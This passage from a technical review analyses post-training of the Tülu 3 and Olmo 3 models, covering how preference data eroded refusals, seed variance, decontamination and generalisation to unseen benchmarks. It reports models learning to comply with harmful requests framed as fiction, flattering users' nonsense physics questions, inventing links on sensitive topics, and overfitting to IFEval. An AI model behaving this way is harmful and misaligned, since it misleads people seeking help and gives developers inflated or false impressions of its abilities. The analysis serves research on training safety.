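They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity between $d_i$ and $v$. A pair ranks high if moving from its rejected response to its chosen one resembles moving from refusal to compliance. As a check, they added $v$ to the SFT model's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests far more often, but only when the prompt included a formatting instruction, so $v$ had captured this particular failure.

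In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or sexually explicit request, and the rejected one refused. Many of these prompts also had detailed instructions about tone and format. The lowest-ranked pairs had the opposite labels, so the dataset was teaching both lessons at once. Goodfire then changed the data and repeated DPO from the SFT model:

| Change to the 378,000 pairs | Reduction in harmful responses |
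|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the chosen and rejected responses in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove every pair with a response from any of four generator models | 84% |

Removing 8 percent of the pairs prevented most of the harmful responses, so dilution cannot be the main cause of this failure. The model was learning it from the preference labels. The same thing probably happened in Tülu 3, which uses the same method, but the experiment tested only one narrow failure, not the jailbreaks on which Tülu 3's resistance fell most.

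Removing or swapping pairs slightly increased needless refusals, and swapping also slightly lowered the GSM8K score. The 84 percent figure is not directly comparable with the others, because excluding four of the 20 generator models removes far more data. If all 20 appeared equally often, more than a third of the pairs would be removed. The four models ranked as most responsible also differed between ranking methods, which makes it hard to attribute the behaviour to any one model.

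Once the researchers had built the vector, ranking all the pairs this way took about 12 GPU-hours, or roughly $30. Having an LLM judge rate the toxicity of every response cost $500 and led to a smaller reduction when they removed 30,000 pairs, though the judge did better when they removed the smallest number of pairs.

### What Olmo 3's preference data taught

In the Goodfire study *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict such effects before training. They used the preference pairs in Dolci, Ai2's public post-training data for Olmo 3, and a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations down into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. They measured which features were more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, assuming that DPO would strengthen those features.

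For Llama 3.1 8B, these predictions explained about 90 percent of the variation in how much groups of features changed during DPO (R² = 0.9). Predictions tied to a particular kind of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58). Many of those prompt types make up only about 0.1 percent of the data, so their effects are harder to detect.

Bhalla and colleagues confirmed one prediction, that DPO would make models refuse fewer harmful requests, on two Llama models and two Olmo models with 7B to 70B parameters. DPO also lowered refusals of harmless requests, in line with the XSTest gains in Tülu 3. According to the paper, all four runs used Dolci, but according to Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of the same research, the 70B Llama run used the Tülu 3 preference data. If the summary is right, that run is direct evidence that the Tülu 3 preference data weakens safeguards.

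*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, by a separate group (Sun, Conmy and Engels), reports the same direction of change in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, whose safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. The group could also predict changes in the model's values from the preference data alone, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

Many of the pairs behind the loss in the Goodfire study used fiction or a hypothetical scenario to justify a harmful request, and the chosen response accepted the framing. To counter their effect, Bhalla and colleagues tried removing data, steering the model's activations during training, and reward shaping, which changes the reward to

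$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,s(x,y)$$

Here $s(x,y)$ measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently raised refusals of harmful requests without also raising needless refusals, and it kept much of DPO's gain on general benchmarks. Removing pairs can only prevent the model from learning to comply from them, whereas a larger $\lambda$ can make it refuse more than it would have learned to from the data.

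### Behaviour that no benchmark was looking for

The same method turned up changes that a developer would be unlikely to test for:

- **Flattery about physics.** The DPO model praised users who sent it nonsensical but profound-sounding physics questions, where the SFT model had replied neutrally. On general tests of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, the two models scored about the same.
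- **Invented links.** On sensitive topics, the DPO model gave many more links to outside resources, and almost all the links that the researchers checked were made up.
- **Benchmark recognition.** The DPO model was better at naming the benchmark that a question came from.
- **Strange fan fiction.** One group of pairs rewarded stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish. The rejected responses politely declined to write them.

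An average over general benchmarks would not show any of these. The invented links are probably the most harmful, because a person looking for help on a sensitive topic may rely on them.

The unintended behaviours were also hard to remove. The best intervention for each behaviour reduced it on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically reliable, and it was partial. After the researchers removed examples matching the fan fiction behaviour from the preference data, DPO still strengthened that behaviour somewhat. They then found a much larger group of similar examples in the SFT data.

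Ai2 (2026) discussed the findings in September and emphasised that this kind of tracing depends on open data. Goodfire needed the individual chosen and rejected responses, the checkpoints from before and after DPO, and a recipe it could rerun.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an attempt to remove broad behaviours that Olmo 3 7B acquired during a scaled-down version of SFT. The researchers ranked the training examples with probes, an LLM judge and methods adapted from Goodfire's, then removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. Even with open data, this often worked no better than removing examples at random, with refusal as the main exception. Many different SFT examples may teach a broad behaviour such as a general writing style, so enough remain after filtering to teach it. Refusals are easier to isolate, which makes the loss of jailbreak resistance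 one of the more fixable side effects of preference training.

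## How far can the differences be trusted beyond the benchmarks used?

A difference between two recipes may disappear when both models are retrained, because chance affects every run. It may also hold on the benchmark that guided the work but not on another test of the same skill. For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues published repeated SFT runs, which bear on the first problem, and scores on benchmarks they did not look at during development, which bear on the second.

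### How much do repeated runs differ?

The random seed controls chance elements of training, such as the order of the examples. Lambert and colleagues ran the final SFT recipe with five seeds at 8B and three at 70B. The average scores were 59.8 (three times), 59.9 and 60.1 at 8B, and 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 at 70B. The standard deviation is about 0.13 points at 8B and 1.3 at 70B, and for a difference between two single runs it is √2 times as large. By the usual two-standard-deviation rule, two single SFT runs must differ by about 0.4 points at 8B, or 3.8 at 70B, for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Three runs give only a crude estimate, so the true figure for 70B could be much smaller or larger.

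The table compares the main differences in average score with the range across seeds.

| Comparison | Difference in average score | Range across SFT seeds |
|---|---|---|
| New SFT mixture over the Tülu 2 mixture, 8B | 11.8 | 0.3 |
| New SFT mixture over the Tülu 2 mixture, 70B | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| DPO, 8B | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| DPO, 70B | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Removing one group of SFT datasets, 8B | 1.2 to 2.1 | 0.3 |
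| Best over worst published preference mix, 8B | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Best over worst LLM judge | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| RLVR, 8B | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| RLVR, 70B | 0.0 | 2.6 |

The gain from the new SFT mixture is far too large to be noise. The seed range is only a rough guide to whether the gains from DPO and RLVR are noise. The models before and after DPO share an SFT checkpoint, so variation between SFT runs cancels out when comparing their scores. But DPO adds its own variation, which Lambert and colleagues did not measure.

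Two rows of Tülu 3's preference-mixing table list the same five ingredients, yet one has an average of 62.27 and the other 61.25. If the two runs were identical, chance can move an 8B DPO result by a full point. Nine of the 14 published mixes are within 1.02 points of the best, so their order would mean very little. But the runs may have differed in a way the table doesn't show. For example, its caption mentions persona data for mathematics and coding, which have no columns in the table.

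A later measurement makes a gap of that size plausible. In Li's 2026 comparison of DPO variants, standard DPO on a 1.5B model had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on GSM8K across five seeds. If twelve benchmarks each varied that much independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and the difference between two runs' averages would have a standard deviation of about 0.9. Li used a smaller model and different data, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the 0.7-point spread among LLM judges and the 0.4-point average gain from RLVR could both be noise.

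Lambert and colleagues concluded from the seed runs that training several times is important, and they released the best SFT run at each size. The released models are therefore slightly better than a typical run of the recipe. The three 70B runs average 71.5, so a typical run would have beaten the Tülu 2 mixture by 7.9 points instead of 9.0. At 8B the difference between the best run and the average is only 0.2 points. The removal experiments compare single runs with the best of five, so each measured loss is also about 0.2 points too large.

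A limited number of test questions adds another kind of error. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score in points is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of Tülu 3 8B's score is about 0.9 points on GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, and 1.6 on IFEval, which has 541 prompts. For the difference between two such scores, it is about 1.4 points on GSM8K and 2.3 on IFEval, or somewhat less when both models answer the same questions. RLVR's 3.3-point gain on GSM8K is more than twice its standard error, but its 1.3-point gain on IFEval is well below its standard error. The gain in mathematics is therefore better supported than the gain in the overall average.

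### What decontamination removed

A benchmark score also means little if the model has trained on the questions. To find such overlap, Lambert and colleagues tried matching whole prompts, matching short sequences of tokens, and comparing embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning). Embeddings can in principle catch paraphrases, but the team could not reliably tell a paraphrase from a question on a similar subject. They chose to match sequences of eight tokens, and compared only the prompts because developers often regenerate the responses.

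For example, suppose the test question is "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many does she sell in all?" and a training prompt is identical except that it has 20 loaves. Counting each word as one token and ignoring punctuation, the question has 22 tokens. The 18 tokens after the changed number match without a break, so each belongs to a shared eight-token sequence. The first three words also match, but that run is too short to count. The overlap is 18 out of 22, or 82 percent, above the 50 percent threshold. A training prompt that told the same story in different words would have no overlap.

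The table shows some of the largest overlaps, all well above the 2 percent limit for a dataset.

| Dataset | Share of benchmark questions with an overlap | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Evol CodeAlpaca | HumanEval 70.7% | Removed 3.5% of the dataset |
| WildChat, GPT-4 part | Do-Anything-Now 54.0%, JailbreakTrigger 9.0% | Removed 5.4% |
| WildGuardMix | Do-Anything-Now 39.7%, JailbreakTrigger 19.0% | Removed 1.1% |
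| NuminaMath-TIR | MATH 18.2% | Removed 11.3% |
| Daring Anteater | MATH 30.7% | Left it out |
| ShareGPT | AlpacaEval 19.2%, TruthfulQA 19.1% | Left it out |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Do-Anything-Now 90.3%, AlpacaEval 46.5% | Left it out |

A small part of a training set can cover most of a benchmark. In Evol CodeAlpaca, 3.5 percent of the examples overlapped with over two thirds of HumanEval. Collections of real conversations had some of the largest overlaps, probably because people paste benchmark questions into chatbots.

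These figures also cast doubt on some older scores. ShareGPT, which the first two Tülu mixtures included, overlaps with nearly a fifth of TruthfulQA. This may partly explain why the TruthfulQA score fell by 2.6 points at 8B when the team replaced the Tülu 2 mixture. UltraFeedback overlaps more directly because it contains some of TruthfulQA's own prompts, so the Tülu 3 team used a version without them.

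Even careful decontamination misses paraphrases, and it cannot be applied to Llama 3.1's pretraining data, which is unpublished. It also cannot detect training on a benchmark's format. For example, the persona prompts with constraints pass the check although they closely match what IFEval tests.

### What carried over to unseen benchmarks

The unseen suite is a check on that problem for every core skill except safety. Lambert and colleagues designed its prompts separately and tried to phrase them as a user would, with clear instructions and no worked examples formatted as earlier conversation turns. The table gives the scores after each training stage (SFT, DPO and RLVR).

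| Unseen benchmark | Development benchmark for the same skill | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, expert-level science questions | MMLU | 31.9 → 31.2 → 35.7 | 43.3 → 48.0 → 48.0 |
| AGIEval English, questions from admission and aptitude tests | BBH | 56.2 → 61.8 → 59.3 | 73.2 → 75.0 → 75.0 |
| DeepMind Mathematics, 56 categories of problem | MATH | 32.3 → 33.0 → 35.4 | 49.7 → 49.4 → 49.8 |
| BigCodeBench, hard subset | HumanEval | 11.5 → 9.5 → 7.4 | 12.2 → 23.0 → 21.6 |
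| IFEval-OOD, new constraints | IFEval | 17.6 → 23.9 → 24.3 | 26.8 → 26.4 → 27.8 |
| Average | | 29.9 → 31.9 → 32.4 | 41.0 → 44.4 → 44.4 |

The averages support the order of the stages, since DPO raised them at both sizes and RLVR did no harm. The individual skills are less consistent. At 70B, BigCodeBench accounts for about two thirds of the DPO gain. At 8B, the BigCodeBench score fell at each stage, from about 17 solved tasks to 14 and then 11 out of 148. *Tülu 3* says later training improves performance on this harder unseen coding test, which is true only of the 70B model. The loss of six tasks at 8B is small enough to be chance, but it does not support the claim for that model.

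Mathematics shows the clearest mismatch. DPO raised the 8B model's MATH score by 10.5 points but its score on DeepMind Mathematics, an unseen test, by only 0.7. At 70B, it raised the MATH score by 8.6 points and lowered the DeepMind Mathematics score by 0.3. Lambert and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted to MATH to some extent and attributed most of this to formatting. MATH often expects answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language, and the trained models tended to use LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics as well. This often disrupted their reasoning and also made the answer-extraction program fail. Some of the missing gain may therefore be correct answers that the program could not read. Rescoring the saved responses with a more tolerant program would show how many.

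RLVR's smaller gain on MATH carried over better. At 8B, RLVR added 1.7 points on MATH and 2.4 on DeepMind Mathematics. The benefit of including mathematics data in SFT also carried over. The 8B SFT model trained without it scored 8.0 points lower on MATH and 9.0 lower on DeepMind Mathematics.

Prompt format can change scores on DeepMind Mathematics by more than any training stage did. In trials on other models, Lambert and colleagues compared their prompt with one adapted from the evaluation of base models. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 54.7 with the new prompt and 21.2 with the older style, while a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the Tülu 2 mixture scored 13.6 with the new prompt and 21.7 with the older style. A gap between development and unseen scores therefore reflects changes in both the questions and the prompt format.

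The team also ran the SFT removal experiments on the unseen suite. The table gives the change in average score on the five pairs of benchmarks above.

| Data removed from the 8B SFT mixture | Development benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | −1.3 | −1.1 |
| Safety data | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Persona data | −4.3 | −0.5 |
| Mathematics data | −1.9 | −2.5 |

WildChat and the mathematics data each have an effect of similar size in both columns, so these are among the more trustworthy findings about the SFT mixture. Most of the persona data's apparent value disappears on the unseen benchmarks because it came from IFEval.

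### A lead over Llama that did not carry over

On the development suite, the finished Tülu 3 models beat Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models, which start from the same base models. Tülu's lead was 2.2 points at 8B and 2.1 at 70B. Safety has no unseen counterpart, and without it the leads shrink to 1.4 and 1.2 points. On the unseen suite, the order of the averages reverses, and Llama leads on every benchmark except GPQA:

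| Unseen benchmark | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu 3 70B | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 35.7 | 28.8 | 48.0 | 43.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 44.3 | 49.1 | 65.8 | 68.3 |
| AGIEval English | 59.3 | 64.2 | 75.0 | 77.8 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 35.4 | 39.3 | 49.8 | 62.4 |
| BigCodeBench, hard subset | 7.4 | 15.5 | 21.6 | 26.4 |
| IFEval-OOD | 24.3 | 26.1 | 27.8 | 34.5 |
| HREF | 32.7 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 45.6 |
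| Average | 34.2 | 37.4 | 47.2 | 51.3 |

(The paper gives Llama 8B an average of 36.4, but its seven scores average 37.4.)

Lambert and colleagues describe Tülu 3 as generalising well because its scores usually fall between those of Llama Instruct and Hermes 3, another set of models built on Llama 3.1. They add that Meta may have used some of the benchmarks during development, which is a reasonable caution because only Tülu's developers are known to have avoided doing so. But Llama also led on IFEval-OOD and HREF, which Ai2 had only just created.

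HREF tests 11 kinds of task, such as summarising and brainstorming, mostly by having an LLM judge compare responses. Its results may favour Llama, because the judge is Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and the baseline responses come from Llama 3.1 405B Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 may favour Tülu, because its judge is a GPT-4 model and GPT-4o chose the preferred responses in Tülu's training data. Tülu 3 8B beat Llama by 10.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost by 5.8 on HREF, so neither result alone shows which is the better chat model. Without HREF, Llama still leads on the unseen suite by 2.8 points at 8B and 4.2 at 70B.

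### New constraints exposed a narrow skill

IFEval-OOD uses the same format as IFEval but has 52 different constraints. One asks for an emoji at the end of every sentence, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. Tülu 3 8B scored 82.4 on IFEval and 24.3 on IFEval-OOD. Some of the new constraints are harder, so the 58-point gap can't all be attributed to overfitting.

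The removal experiment is stronger evidence. Without the persona data, the 8B SFT model scored 19.2 points lower on IFEval, but its IFEval-OOD score barely changed, going from 17.6 to 18.0. If those data had taught a general ability to follow precise instructions, the IFEval-OOD score should have fallen too. Lambert and colleagues concluded that models with high IFEval scores are probably overfitting to the benchmark's particular constraints. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a similar gap, scoring 80.6 on IFEval and 26.1 on IFEval-OOD, so the problem is not specific to Tülu.

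### Did training on more constraints close the gap?

Several of the Tülu 3 researchers took up this question in a follow-up study, *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025). They introduced IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 constraints that do not appear in IFEval, such as writing two declarative sentences for every question. They also wrote 29 other constraints for training, each with a program to check it.

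They then trained the Tülu 3 8B DPO model with GRPO on instructions from the Tülu 3 SFT data, adding several constraints to a prompt. The constraints came from the 29 new types and the 25 in IFEval.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
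| DPO model after the new training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The new training raised the IFBench score by 19.1 points, so practice on some constraints does help with others. But the gap narrowed only from 55.6 points to 47.6. Scores on constraints about word choice rose from 7.0 to 48.1, while those on counting rose only from 45.3 to 53.1. The same researchers wrote the training and test constraints, and they designed the training set around skills that models lacked, such as copying and counting. A training set written without that knowledge might have helped less.

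Other experiments in the study show how narrow the learning can be. Models trained on a separate range of values from the test, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20, consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better. Combining several constraints in one training prompt also helped, even though IFBench prompts contain at most two.

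Pyatkin and colleagues also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and checking programs. Starting from the Tülu DPO model, GRPO scored 10.0 points higher than DPO on IFEval (89.7 vs. 79.7) but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench (30.6 vs. 29.3). Testing only on IFEval would have led them to greatly overestimate the advantage of reinforcement learning for new constraints.

*VerIF* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. Its training data covered five types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. Reinforcement learning on these improved performance on most of the constraint types in IFEval, which the paper interprets as generalisation to unseen types. However, the gains were larger for the types in the training data, and constraints on how a response starts or ends showed no clear gain. IFEval is also an easier test of generalisation than IFBench, because many IFBench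 constraints are less similar to the five training types.

The training that raised these scores made the responses worse in other ways. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12.2 points. GPT-4.1 also rated how well the responses answered each prompt with its constraint removed, and its ratings were lower after the new training than before. In an extreme example, the model answered a question about a flower shop's most profitable price by just repeating the keywords the prompt required.

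To counter this, Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model. A response that met a constraint gained 1 point if the reward model scored it above 7, and lost half a point otherwise. AlpacaEval 2 recovered to 31.6, but IFBench dropped to 30, only 4.5 points above the DPO model. They stopped that run at 1,100 steps, and longer training might have recovered more. In these results, most of the gain on new constraints came from a model that had become worse at answering the request.

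Reasoning before answering may work better. Llama 3.1 8B, trained directly from the base model with a prompt that encourages reasoning, scored 54.1 on IFBench, compared with 44.6 for the Tülu model. That run also allowed longer responses and had no KL penalty, so reasoning may not be the only cause. Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, a larger reasoning model with a longer reinforcement learning run, later scored 93.8 on IFEval and 68.1 on IFBench. The gap between the two benchmarks can therefore shrink much further, though 25.7 points remained.

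### Limits of the experimental design

The Tülu 3 team made its choices one after another and tested them on different models. It compared chat templates using Llama 3.0 and an unfinished SFT mixture, and preference algorithms using an early SFT checkpoint. It tuned most of the preference mix at the 8B size. Each comparison was fair when the team made it, but the team did not repeat the earlier ones with the final recipe. The unequal tuning of DPO, PPO and SimPO is part of the same problem.

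Choosing the best of several results biases the score upward by a predictable amount. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of $s$, the best of three is on average about $0.85s$ above the mean, the best of five $1.16s$ and the best of ten $1.54s$. Lambert and colleagues tried two DPO starting points and several KL penalties for the 8B RLVR stage, evaluated the model every 100 steps, and chose the checkpoint with the best results on MATH and IFEval. If those candidates had varied independently with a standard deviation of half a point, choosing the best of ten would have produced an apparent gain of almost 0.8 points by chance alone. The actual bias is smaller because checkpoints from the same run are similar. The best GSM8K and IFEval scores among the 8B runs were 89.4 and 84.8, both higher than the released model's, but those runs tended to do worse on other benchmarks.

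Small benchmarks make such selection riskier. Pyatkin and colleagues cite *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert et al., 2025), which found that reasoning models had overfitted to small benchmarks such as AIME 2024. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so each one is worth over 3 percentage points in a single attempt.

The overall average also depends on how the team grouped its tests. All twelve scores have equal weight, but HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval with stricter checks, so coding counts twice, while safety counts once even though its score combines six tests. Averaging within each of the six skills and then across them lowers the DPO gain from 4.1 points to 3.3 at 8B and from 3.6 to 2.8 at 70B, because the loss in safety then has twice the weight. DPO still clearly helps, and the RLVR gain hardly changes.

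Neither suite has a multilingual benchmark, but the lack of an unseen safety test matters more for comparisons with other models. Safety was one of Tülu 3's largest advantages over Llama 3.1 Instruct, at 10.3 points for the 8B model and 11.8 for the 70B model. Two of the safety tests are closely related to the training data, so this lead should be checked on jailbreaks and harmful requests from another source.
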